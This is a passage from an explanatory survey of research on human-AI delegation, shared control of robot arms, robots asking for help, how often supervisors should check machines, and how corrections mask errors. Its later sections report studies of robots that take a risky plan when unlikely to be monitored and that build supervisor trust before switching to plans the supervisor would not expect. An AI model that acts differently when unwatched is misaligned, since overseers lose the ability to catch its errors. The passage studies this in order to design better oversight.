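The deferral rule compares the person's 80% accuracy with the machine's 90% in every case, so it never defers and the team scores 90%. No rule that uses only the machine's inputs could do better. The machine's confidence is perfectly calibrated, since it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90%. An operator who compares overall trust in the machine with overall self-confidence also hands over everything and scores 90%. The team reaches 96% only when the person recognises the hidden tenth of cases and takes them over.

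Taking over more often would not help by itself, because taking over 100 cases at random lowers the expected total to 890. But the human's recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Someone who spots only half of the hidden cases, and takes over 100 ordinary ones by mistake, still brings the total to about 912, because a correct takeover gains more than three times what a mistaken one loses. This gain depends on the human doing better than the machine in the hidden cases.

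Some handovers therefore have to start with the human. Before the robot sets off, the hospital supervisor who knows about the new glass partition can send a porter on the ten runs that pass it and delegate the rest. The supervisor could also mark the partition on the robot's map, which would give the robot the information to handle those runs or ask for help with them. Marking the map is better where possible, because it also works when the supervisor is off duty. But a supervisor can't enter every relevant fact in time, and some facts are hard to put into a form the machine can use.

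### How people delegate in experiments

To take over the right cases, people need to judge an AI's reliability separately for each kind of work. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether they do in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 American adults work on three tasks, in varying order, with what appeared to be a single AI assistant. The researchers scripted its answers to be correct 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, before seeing its answer. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right in the next round.

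Participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have given how firmly they said they held their initial beliefs. When the evidence called for a drop from 70% to 60%, they typically went down to about 65%. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* also reports slow learning. Its participants' trust did not follow the automation's changing reliability, even though they got immediate feedback on their performance.

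Expectations also seemed to carry over from one task to the next. Participants whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of a task started the next one about three points higher, although the AI's accuracy on one task gave no information about its accuracy on the next. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as people forming a single overall impression of the assistant. The data would also fit if some people are more optimistic about AI in every task. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over almost disappeared and was no longer statistically significant. But each person changed tasks only twice, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

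Participants' choices in the study by Biswas and colleagues fit Lee and Moray's account better than those of Wiczorek and Meyer's students did. Biswas and colleagues estimated that a ten-point higher belief in the AI went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and ten points more self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. The results may differ because these participants had to choose between the AI's answer and their own, whereas the students saw the aid's advice beside each picture and could let it influence them slightly.

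In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied people who knew their subject well and wanted to win. They ran two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams, who chose their AI teammates from 16 agents. In one part of the game, a moderator read clues that went from hard to easy, and any human or AI player could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned ten points. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and shut all its members out of the question. Between questions, teams could "mute" an AI teammate, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game. They had to decide without knowing what it would answer, so muting was a choice about delegation. The researchers recorded 387 such choices.

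In one game, an agent heard the start of a description of a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. Most muting was sensible, as teams muted less when an agent had recently been accurate and up to 30% more on topics where the agents were weaker, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible with advance knowledge of every question and answer. The ninth, a strong team, muted too aggressively and lost points that its agents would have won.

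Timing was harder, and only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment. 73% came too late, often after the agent had lost the team points. The remaining 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in a game of twenty. These estimates rest on a reconstruction of what would have happened otherwise, and Gor and colleagues admit that nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly if the agent had not answered. The agents also ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1, so their weak topics are a poor guide to those of current systems, though how people react to a teammate's mistakes probably changes more slowly.

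The teams did very well when they could combine their knowledge with the agents'. In another part of the game, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers and made a final decision. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. Someone who relied only on the agents, and picked the right one whenever either was right, would have scored 77.6%. Like the formula that combines answers, the teams' approach required human attention on every question.

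Gor and colleagues recommend letting people control an AI's involvement by topic or difficulty instead of with a single on/off switch. Each game in their tournaments had a theme, so muting an agent for a whole game came close to muting it for a topic. Most supervisors have a more mixed workload. In the example of the hidden tenth, someone with only an on/off switch can get either 900 or 800 decisions right, but not 960.

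## Sharing control and having the machine ask for help

Under shared autonomy, a person and a machine steer at the same time, so nobody has to decide in advance which of them will do the job. Most of the research concerns robot arms that a person operates with a joystick, keys or body movements. An arm may have seven joints, but a joystick controls only a few directions at once, so even picking up a cup is slow. The robot can do the fine positioning, but the person understands the task better. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) gives the example of a user who knows that the arm should move more carefully near a glass of water than near a box of tissues.

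### Blending two commands

In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), the same researchers describe a simple way to combine the two:

movement = (1 − *a*)*U* + *aP*

Here *U* is the user's command, *P* is the movement the robot predicts the user wants, and *a* is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose a user wants to move the arm straight ahead, but it drifts 4 cm to the left for every 10 cm forward. If the robot has predicted the goal correctly and *a* is 0.5, the drift shrinks to 2 cm.

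To compute *P*, the robot first has to predict the user's goal. One method takes the user's route so far, adds the shortest route from there to an object, and compares the total with the shortest route to that object from the start. If the user would have made a long detour to reach the bottle, they probably don't want it. On recorded movements, this method identified the right object for much more of the time than picking the object nearest to the hand.

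The robot's share of control usually rises with its confidence in its prediction, but the rise can be gradual or steep. Dragan and Srinivasa compared two settings with eight students, who controlled a robot arm by moving their own bodies to grasp one of two objects. In the timid setting, the robot's share rose gradually and never reached full control. In the aggressive setting, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers made the robot's prediction start out wrong in half of the tasks.

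Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong prediction added 30 seconds. When the robot was wrong, the timid setting was clearly better. On hard tasks where the robot was right, every participant was faster with the aggressive setting. The researchers estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases, which implies that each wrong case loses about five times as much time as each right one saves.

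Participants mostly preferred whichever setting was faster, but some chose timid help on easy tasks even though it took slightly longer, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements in the aggressive setting without realising that they were no longer steering. This is harmless while the robot's prediction is right, but they may be slow to notice when it is wrong. The journal article that followed, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

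### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that must pick one goal before it can help is of little use when the table is crowded. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) had the robot keep a probability for every goal and choose the movement with the lowest expected cost across all of them. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user wants the cup and a 40% chance that they want the bottle. Moving left would save two seconds if they want the cup and waste three if they want the bottle, so on average it gains nothing. Moving forward saves two seconds either way, so the robot can do that before it knows which one they want.

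The probabilities come from a model of how people steer, in which users are exponentially more likely to choose better actions, so they usually head for their goal but sometimes slip. After each command, the robot uses Bayes' rule to shift the probabilities towards the goals that make that command likely. Javdani and colleagues count only the user's commands as evidence. If the robot also counted its own added movements, acting on a guess would by itself raise the robot's confidence in that guess.

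Computing the best movement exactly is too hard, so the robot plans as if it will learn the user's goal at the next step. This makes the calculation fast, but it also means the robot never asks what the user wants or moves in order to find out.

Ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup with this system and with a blending system. They were significantly faster with the new system and gave significantly less joystick input. Yet they tended to prefer blending, giving an average rating of 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant the new system. The preference was not statistically significant, but it surprised the researchers because participants recognised that they had been faster with the new system. Participants felt less in control with it, and one complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own.

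People who liked the system gave only enough input to steer it to the right object and let it do the rest. One person never moved the joystick along one axis because the system always moved in that direction on its own. This saves effort, but it also gives the robot fewer commands it could use to detect that it has the wrong goal.

### When the user wants a fourth object

Both methods assume that the user's goal is on the robot's list. Suppose the robot knows about a bottle, a cup and a plate, but the user wants reading glasses that its camera has missed. The glasses are straight ahead, the bottle is 90° to the right, the cup is 135° to the left and the plate is directly behind. All four are far enough away that these directions stay roughly the same as the robot moves.

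The joystick has eight directions, 45° apart. To illustrate the exponential model, suppose the probability that a user presses a direction is proportional to exp(−*s*), where *s* is the number of steps between that direction and the direction of the goal. Each extra step then makes a direction about 2.7 times less likely. The user presses the direction of the goal 47% of the time, each direction one step away 17% of the time, each direction two steps away 6.4%, each direction three steps away 2.3%, and the opposite direction 0.9%.

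The user presses forward. This has a probability of 6.4% if they want the bottle, 2.3% if they want the cup and 0.9% if they want the plate. All three are poor explanations, but the robot assumes that one of them is true, so it divides each probability by the sum of the three. The bottle's probability rises from one third to 67%.

If *p* is the probability of the likeliest of three goals, one way to set the robot's share is (3*p* − 1)/2. This is 0 when the robot has no idea and 1 when it is certain. As the user keeps pressing forward, this happens:

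| Forward presses so far | Probability of the bottle | Robot's share of control | Where the arm goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | Diagonally, forward and to the right |
| 2 | 87% | 80% | Four times as far right as forward |
| 3 | 95% | 93% | About twelve times as far right as forward |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | Almost straight to the right |

The user has only asked for the glasses, but the robot now assigns a 99% probability to the bottle. Trying to correct the robot doesn't help much. If the user presses forward-left after the third forward press, the robot counts this as evidence for the cup, and after four such presses it rates the cup most likely, at 73%.

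Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, observed the same failure with a simulated seven-joint arm programmed with two goals. When they steered it perfectly towards a third, the probability it assigned to one of the known goals quickly rose to 1, which would have left the user with no control. Tracking a probability for each known goal doesn't prevent this, because the missing goal isn't among them. A rule based on distance also failed, because the route to the new goal passed close to a known one, where the robot took over and the user had to steer against it.

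### Recognising that no known goal fits

The robot in the example had enough evidence to avoid this mistake. Someone pressing the joystick at random would press forward 12.5% of the time, about twice as often as someone who wanted the bottle. Every goal on the robot's list therefore explains the user's behaviour worse than chance does. Dividing by the sum hid this because it kept only how likely the goals were relative to each other.

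The method that Zurek and colleagues propose keeps the absolute fit as well. They add a number β to the model that sets how strongly people favour good actions. With a high β the user nearly always takes the best route to the goal, and with a β of 0 they move at random. Other systems usually fix β at 1. Here the robot instead estimates it for each goal from what the user has done:

β = *tk* / (2 × excess cost)

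In this formula, *t* is the number of time steps so far and *k* is the number of dimensions in the robot's movement command. The excess cost is the cost of the user's route, assuming they finish it as well as possible from here, minus the cost of the best route from the start. The robot picks the most likely goal and sets its own share of control to 1 − 1/β, or to 0 if β is 1 or less.

Suppose a user has steered for ten steps in three dimensions, so *tk* is 30. If the excess cost for the most likely goal is 3, β is 5 and the robot gets 80% of the control. If the excess cost is 30, β is 0.5 and the user keeps full control. In the joystick example, the best-fitting β is 0 for all three objects, so the user would reach the glasses without interference.

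When β is low for every known goal, the robot can also treat its list as incomplete and ask the user to demonstrate the new task a few times. It then adds the task to its list and can help with it next time. In the simulated trials, this worked for a new location and for a new skill, pouring from a cup. In a user study by Zurek and colleagues, their method did significantly better than earlier ones on tasks that weren't on the robot's list and still performed well on those that were.

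The method has trouble with clumsy users. Someone whose hand shakes badly may take such a crooked route to the bottle that no goal seems to fit, and the robot would then withdraw its help from the person who needs it most. The method can also fail when a goal the robot doesn't know about lies in line with one it does. If the user wants the glasses right behind the bottle, every command fits reaching for the bottle until the arm gets there, so β stays high and the robot helps the user reach the wrong object.

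### Recognising a missing feature

A robot may know its goal but not what the user cares about along the way. Suppose it is carrying coffee across a table, and the user pushes its arm aside to keep the cup away from a laptop. The robot scores routes by a weighted sum of features, such as height above the table, and normally learns from a push by adjusting the weights. If it has no feature for distance to the laptop, it can only adjust the weights of the features it has. If the push also lifted the arm slightly, the robot would learn that the user likes cups carried higher.

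In 2018, Andreea Bobu and others introduced a way for a robot to check whether the features it knows explain a user's push. As *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the robot computes the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount as the actual push. A user who cared only about those features would have had no reason to push harder. The robot's confidence that these features explain the push is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the actual and smallest forces.

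Suppose the user pushes with a force of 5 units. If the smallest sufficient push is 4.9 units, the squares of the two forces differ by about 1, and the known features explain the push well. If 1 unit would have been enough, the squares differ by 24, and the robot's confidence is about 24 times lower. The robot then hardly changes its weights, because most of the effort must have been aimed at something those features don't capture.

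However, low confidence doesn't show what is wrong. The robot may lack the feature, or it may have learned the feature with the laptop in one place and fail to apply it when someone moves the laptop. If the robot always assumes the feature is missing, it will keep learning new features for the same object. Lourenço and colleagues' method distinguishes the two cases by shifting both the planned route and the corrected route back to where the object used to be. If an existing feature explains the push there, that feature belongs to the object and should move with it. Otherwise, the robot asks the user to teach the missing feature.

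The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with a laptop and a vase. Near the laptop's new position, neither feature changed when the user pushed the arm, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 to 18.6 while the vase feature stayed at zero, and the robot correctly linked the laptop feature to the object that had moved. The researchers assume that each push concerns only one feature, and someone has to choose how low the confidence must be before the robot acts on it. They also leave open how to tell a missing feature from a user whose behavior doesn't fit the model, the same problem as with the shaking hand.

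### What obedience costs

A robot that always yields to a person also carries out that person's mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out how much this worsens the results. In its model, a human gives an order at each step and the robot may take a different action. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from the orders. The probability that the human gives a particular order again rises exponentially with how good the order is.

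They define the autonomy advantage as the extra reward the robot expects over following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. They prove that a robot with a correct model that makes the best use of past orders never has a negative advantage, and has a positive one unless the human is perfectly rational. This works because the human's mistakes are random, so the robot can infer their real preferences from many orders. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, though it takes longer to learn what they want.

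The benefit of letting a robot depart from orders depends on whether it has the correct model of the person's preferences. Suppose a robot fetches someone's lunch, and 10 of their 100 orders are slips that each lose one point. Once the robot has learned the person's tastes, it corrects all ten, which gives it a 10-point advantage over following every order. Now suppose the person also avoids nuts, but the robot's data on each dish covers taste and price and leaves out ingredients. In 15 orders, the dish the robot rates highest contains nuts, so the person chooses another. The robot treats these orders as slips too and brings the dish with nuts. If each of these mistakes loses one point, the advantage falls to −5, and the loss would be far greater if the person had a nut allergy.

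Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where the true preferences depended on ten features. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some would have done better by always obeying. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still gained from their autonomy. The researchers therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. Misjudging how often the human makes mistakes is less serious. The researchers prove that it doesn't change the actions of a robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, which means picking the preferences that make the past orders most probable.

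They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the human's preferences from that order alone and checks whether the order would be the best choice under those preferences. With a full set of features, nearly every order should pass, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences. If too many orders fail, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

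The test resembles the one for missing goals, since both robots stop attributing the user's behaviour to error when nothing they can represent explains it. But ten orders are unlikely to reveal a feature that matters once in a thousand. If none of the first ten lunches involves nuts, the robot passes the test and starts overruling the user.

### Asking for help

A robot can also ask for help, but each request takes the supervisor away from something else, so it has to choose when to ask. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) presents a policy that takes the supervisor's state into account. A simulated robot fetched items from supermarket shelves while its supervisor also had to keep a mouse cursor on a moving ball. For each item, the robot either tried alone or asked the supervisor to steer the arm. When it tried alone, the supervisor could interrupt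 and take over. The robot succeeded with 96% of easy items and 75% of hard ones, where an obstacle blocked the direct path.

The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone and lost 4 when it failed. A request for help earned 1 point, and an interruption earned nothing. On a hard item, trying alone earns an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points if the supervisor lets the robot finish, slightly more than asking. Asking earns more on average once the chance of an interruption exceeds one in five.

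To predict interruptions, the researchers first had 11 students supervise 60 items each, with the robot asking at random, and rate their trust after every item. From this they fitted a model in which the supervisor is more likely to leave the robot alone when they trust it more and when they are more engaged in the tracking task. With a trust of 7 out of 10 and an engagement of 8, the model gives a 13% chance of an interruption on a hard item, so the robot should try alone. With a trust of 5 and an engagement of 4, the chance is just over half, so it should ask. (The actual policy also counts the points from tracking and looks five items ahead.)

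Requests for help also affected trust. In the fitted model, trust keeps 92% of its value from one item to the next, and a request on a hard item adds 0.52. Such a request therefore raises trust if it is below 6.5 and slightly lowers it if it is above. Failures and the supervisor's own interruptions reduced trust.

Five people then tried the policy and a robot that never asked, with 30 items each. The policy had to estimate their trust from their behaviour, because people don't report their trust after every item in real work. The median score was 65.75 with the policy and 57 without it, and total interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Part of that fall is automatic, since nobody can interrupt a robot that has already stopped to ask. The result shows the idea is workable, but with so few participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

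The policy determines how to use the supervisor's attention when the robot's success rates are known. Under this policy, the robot never asks for help with an easy item. It classes an item as easy if it detects no obstacle, so it could class an item behind a clean glass door as easy. The policy also lets the robot try hard items alone when the supervisor is trusting and busy with the other task, which is when they are least likely to notice an unexpected failure. Mangalindan and Srivastava recorded an interruption rate of 9.5% when people had both tasks, compared with 17.3% in an earlier experiment without the tracking task.

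Robots that ask for help whenever their confidence is low have the same problem, and changing the confidence threshold doesn't fix it. Suppose the hospital robot estimates a 99% chance of success on 950 of 1,000 runs, including the ten that pass the glass partition, and a lower chance on the rest. If the threshold is 99% or less, it won't ask for help on any of the ten glass runs. If the threshold is higher, it will ask on all 1,000 runs.

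To ask for help on the glass runs, the robot needs information from outside its confidence score. A map of blind spots learned from human feedback can supply some of it, but only for places where people have already given feedback. In shared control, the user's commands also supply it, because a user who can see the glass will steer away from it, and the robot can detect that this fits none of its goals. A robot working alone receives no such commands. The more reliably it asks for help when its confidence is low, the easier it is for the supervisor to assume that a run without a request is safe.

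## Deciding how often to check

A run without a request for help may still need a check. Whether a check pays depends on how likely it is to prevent a loss, and how large that loss would be. It is worth making when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a software agent pays a company's invoices, and a clerk can check a payment before it goes out. Suppose also that a wrong payment loses €500, the clerk spots 60% of wrong payments, and each check costs €2 of the clerk's time. If the agent gets 0.2% of payments wrong, a check saves 0.002 × 0.6 × 500 = €0.60 on average, which is less than it costs. But if the agent gets 3% wrong for suppliers that have recently changed banks, checking one of those payments saves €9 on average. The break-even error rate is 2 / (0.6 × 500), or one payment in 150.

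The same agent can have an error rate of 0.2% overall and 3% on payments to suppliers with new bank details. If 50 of every 1,000 payments go to such suppliers, those 50 contain 1.5 errors on average and the other 950 contain 0.5.

| Payments the clerk checks | Cost of checking | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| All 1,000 | €2,000 | €600 | −€1,400 |
| The 50 to suppliers with new bank details | €100 | €450 | €350 |

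A company that knew only the overall error rate would conclude that checking is a waste of money, and would lose the €350.

A high error rate alone doesn't justify a check, though. Even for risky payments, checking pays for itself only if the clerk catches more than 13% of the errors. A clerk who sees only the invoice that the agent saw may have no way to recognise a wrong account number. If the clerk checks after the money has gone, and the company can then recover only €50 of each wrong payment, a check on a risky payment saves €0.90. Blocking correct payments by mistake also adds to the cost.

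Supervisors rarely know the exact error rate, but they can use their best estimate. Suppose a new group of suppliers has a one in four chance of having a 3% error rate, and otherwise has the ordinary 0.05%. The expected rate is about 0.8%, which makes a check worth €2.36. A reasonable suspicion can therefore justify checking before anyone has seen an error. The rule leaves out what the clerk learns from a check. A few random checks outside the risky group may be worthwhile because they could reveal a new problem there. Judging how many clean checks justify trust takes a separate calculation.

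### How long to wait between looks

A supervisor decides once whether to check an invoice, but a robot works continuously, so its supervisor has to decide how often to check it. Suppose a hospital robot gets stuck without raising an alarm about once every 50 hours. The staff lose 100 minutes of work for each hour it stays stuck, and checking it takes one minute. If the supervisor checks every *T* hours, a stuck robot waits *T*/2 hours on average before anyone finds it. For each hour of operation, the supervisor then spends an average of 1/*T* minutes checking, and the staff lose an average of 100 × (1/50) × *T*/2 = *T* minutes of work.

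| Time between looks | Minutes spent looking, per hour | Minutes lost, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 hours | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |

The best interval is one hour, but half an hour or two hours costs only 25% more, so a rough estimate is good enough. In general, the best interval is the square root of 2*k*/(*fD*), where *k* is the cost of a check, *f* is the number of failures per hour and *D* is the cost of each hour that a failure goes unnoticed. Because of the square root, a robot that fails a hundred times less often should still be checked a tenth as often.

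Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, worked out a more general procedure for a supervisor who reads the state of a process from time to time and resets the controls according to the best information available. The procedure finds the waiting time between readings that gives the highest payoff. It uses Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of information before anyone has it. For each possible reading, the supervisor works out the best setting and its payoff, then averages these payoffs according to how likely each reading is. If the average exceeds the payoff from carrying on without a new reading by more than the cost of the reading, the supervisor should take it. A new reading is worth almost nothing right after the last one, and becomes more valuable as the process drifts away from that reading.

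People don't necessarily follow the best schedule. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly varying signal and penalized them for each sample they took and for inaccurate predictions. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when these were optimal, so they checked too often, which is the opposite of complacency.

### When a missed failure is the operator's fault

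Even an operator who follows the best schedule will miss some failures. If the best schedule for a gauge is one look an hour, and a fault shows on it for only 20 minutes, an operator who never skips a look will still miss two faults in three. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. An investigator would have to show that the operator looked less often than the optimal rate. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

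*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this standard to a flight simulation in which people did several tasks and automation handled one of them. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculates which way has the lowest penalty. In earlier data, people with constantly reliable automation had monitored it poorly, which looked like complacency. Their monitoring did have a higher penalty than that of other participants, but it became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse as they got used to the reliable machine.

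The model also implies that the best way to sample does not depend on how reliable the automation is, but in the hospital example, a more reliable robot needs fewer checks. The optimum evidently depends on how a model assigns costs, so anyone who accuses an operator of complacency must also justify the costs they assume.

### Dividing attention between machines

A supervisor with several machines also has to decide which to look at. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Eye tracking showed that participants spread their attention about equally across the three throughout the experiment, and they detected failures about equally well on each.

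Checking all displays equally often would be best only by coincidence. Suppose three displays each make 100 decisions, with 30, 15 and 5 errors respectively, and the supervisor has time to check 100 of the 300 decisions. Dividing the checks equally would cover about 17 of the 50 errors, while checking only the least reliable display would cover 30. This comparison assumes that all errors are equally serious. If the most reliable display controls something dangerous and the least reliable one controls the lighting, the supervisor should probably check the most reliable display instead.

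Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people at first trust a set of machines as a whole. In Lee and See's terms, their trust has low specificity. Biswas and colleagues suspected the same of people who used one assistant for three tasks.

Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws the supervisor's attention to the display, but when the automation misses a real problem, the supervisor has to find it without any signal. Participants also detected fewer failures when their workload was high. The chance of catching an error therefore depends on the kind of error and on how busy the supervisor is, although the invoice example fixed it at 60%. A check may be worth much less when the supervisor is busy.

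### When the robot responds to being watched

The discussion so far has assumed that checking has no effect on how often the machine errs. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) considers a robot that chooses its plan according to how likely its supervisor is to check. The robot has to bring an employee a coffee and a parcel. The safe plan takes two trips. The risky plan puts both on one tray, which saves a trip but might spill coffee on the parcel. Some supervisors would accept the risk and others would stop the robot, and it doesn't know which kind it has. It prefers the risky plan when it can avoid being stopped, because it has other work to do, not because it is malicious.

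A supervisor can inspect the plan in advance, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. These are the robot's costs with a supervisor who considers the single tray unsafe:

| Robot's plan | Supervisor inspects the plan | Supervisor watches the robot | Supervisor does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, two trips | 17.80 | 17.80 | 17.80 |
| Risky, one tray | 23.54 | 26.54 | 13.54 |

With this supervisor, the game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which would be a pair of fixed choices where neither side would gain by changing alone. If the supervisor always looks, the robot makes two trips. Looking then wastes time, so the supervisor stops. The robot then switches to one tray, which gives the supervisor a reason to look again.

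The supervisor can instead use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Game theorists would usually look for a mixed-strategy equilibrium, but the robot might then also choose at random and sometimes take the risky plan. Sengupta and colleagues consider this unacceptable where safety matters, so they look for the monitoring probabilities at which the safe plan is always better for the robot. They call the edge of this region the trust boundary.

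If the supervisor inspects the plan with probability *q* and otherwise does nothing, the robot's average penalty for the risky plan is 13.54 + 10*q*, which exceeds 17.80 once *q* is above 43%. If the supervisor watches the robot instead, the penalty is 13.54 + 13*q*, and a probability of 33% is enough. But the supervisor loses 8 points by watching two trips and 0.95 by inspecting the plan. They therefore lose about 0.4 points per task if they inspect 43% of plans, compared with about 2.6 if they watch 33% of deliveries. The supervisor does better by inspecting plans, even though they must do it more often.

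The researchers then gave 32 graduate students a simplified version. Each student divided an hour between monitoring the robot and grading exam papers for pay, with the payoffs shown on the screen. The best choice was to monitor for 32.7% of the hour, or just under 20 minutes. On the first of five trials, five students came close to this, 18 monitored more and nine monitored less. Those nine hoped to earn more from grading but earned less, because the robot chose the risky plan and failed. The students learned their payoff after each trial, and by the last two trials most choices were near the optimum. Even so, 15 students with a high average payoff kept adjusting their strategy and sometimes lost heavily by monitoring too little.

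In the hospital example, checking slightly less often than the best rate is almost as good as checking at the best rate. Here, the robot switches to the risky plan as soon as monitoring falls below the boundary, so a supervisor who is unsure where the boundary lies should stay well above it. The boundary also depends on the robot's losses, such as the 20 points it loses when a supervisor stops it. If it lost only 10, the robot would lose 13.54 points on the risky plan whether or not the supervisor inspected it, and no amount of inspection would make it choose two trips.

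The students made their choices within minutes, so the study provides no evidence about how attention fades over a long shift. Monitoring only deters a machine that can take it into account. A robot that fails to detect a glass door will drive into it no matter how likely it is that someone is watching, so checks on a blind spot are worthwhile only if they catch enough errors to justify the effort.

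### How trust changes the checking rate

Supervisors check a machine more often when they trust it less, and their trust changes as they work with it. Few calculate a monitoring probability. In *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) ran an online study in which people supervised a robot. They used the participants' behaviour to build models that estimate how likely a person is to monitor at a given level of trust, and they suggest using such models in systems designed to withstand complacency.

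In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023) model a robot that considers how trust affects monitoring when it chooses a plan. The supervisor's trust has four levels. In one demonstration, the probability of monitoring is 100% at the lowest level and falls to 74%, 49% and 24% as trust rises. The robot can follow the plan the supervisor expects, which raises trust, or a more efficient one that the supervisor would find surprising. Trust may fall if the supervisor sees the surprising plan, but it rises if the robot reaches its goal unobserved. The robot's best strategy is therefore to follow the expected plan until trust is high, then switch to the more efficient one.

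The researchers recruited 79 people to supervise a robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could monitor the robot or label images for extra points, but they lost points if it failed while they weren't watching. Average trust in the robot that adapted to their trust ended at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that picked plans at random and 0.39 for one that always took the more efficient plan. Adapting to trust was also more efficient for the team than always following the expected plan. These results exclude people who monitored in three rounds or fewer.

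The strategy is safe only if the robot's model of its task is correct, which the paper's model assumes. A robot with a blind spot might follow expected plans for a month, raising its supervisor's trust to the top level, where the supervisor watches about a quarter of its runs. If the robot then starts taking an unfamiliar route, about three in four of those runs go unwatched, and each unwatched run that reaches its goal adds to the supervisor's trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan recognise this danger and suggest that a robot uncertain about its own model should allow for a small chance of failing unwatched and attach a large penalty to it, so that it doesn't gain more trust than it deserves. But a robot can only allow for errors that it represents as possible, so a supervisor needs some checks whose frequency doesn't fall as trust grows.

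### How corrections hide errors

Checking can distort the evidence about a machine. Suppose the hospital robot gets 80% of its deliveries right, and a porter finds and fixes 90% of the wrong ones before anybody complains. The wards then receive 98% of their deliveries correctly. A manager who sees only this figure may decide the robot no longer needs the porter, but without the porter's checks the success rate would drop to 80%.

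Correcting a system's errors can make it look more competent than it is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and measures it with an index, the success rate after correction divided by the success rate before it. In his main worked example, a system has a success rate of 66.7% and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The corrected rate is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.7 = 90%, which gives a masking index of 1.35, so the system looks 35% more competent than it is. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that granted authority based on corrected success rates gave the system 36% too much authority.

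Masking also makes it harder to notice that a machine is getting worse. If the robot's own success rate falls from 80% to 70%, the rate after the porter's corrections falls only from 98% to 97%, which a manager could easily blame on a bad week. If the porter keeps no record of the fixes, nobody can work out the robot's own success rate later, because the corrected deliveries look the same as the ones it got right.

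The remedy is to record each result before and after correction. This doesn't require letting any errors through, because the porter can note where the robot left a delivery and then move it to the right place. Azevedo recommends doing this wherever one part of a system passes work to another, because masking builds up along a chain. In a simulated chain of five stages, each working on the corrected output of the one before, the index rose from 1.77 at the first stage to 2.20 at the last.

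Azevedo also calculates the smallest share of outputs that a reviewer must check to reach a quality target:

share to check = (target − raw success rate) / ((1 − raw success rate) × catch rate)

If the machine is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and the target success rate is 80%, the reviewer has to check 0.25 / 0.2925, or about 85% of outputs. A 90% target would require checking 120% of outputs, which is impossible. Checking everything would raise the success rate only to about 84%, so the company would need a better machine or a better reviewer.

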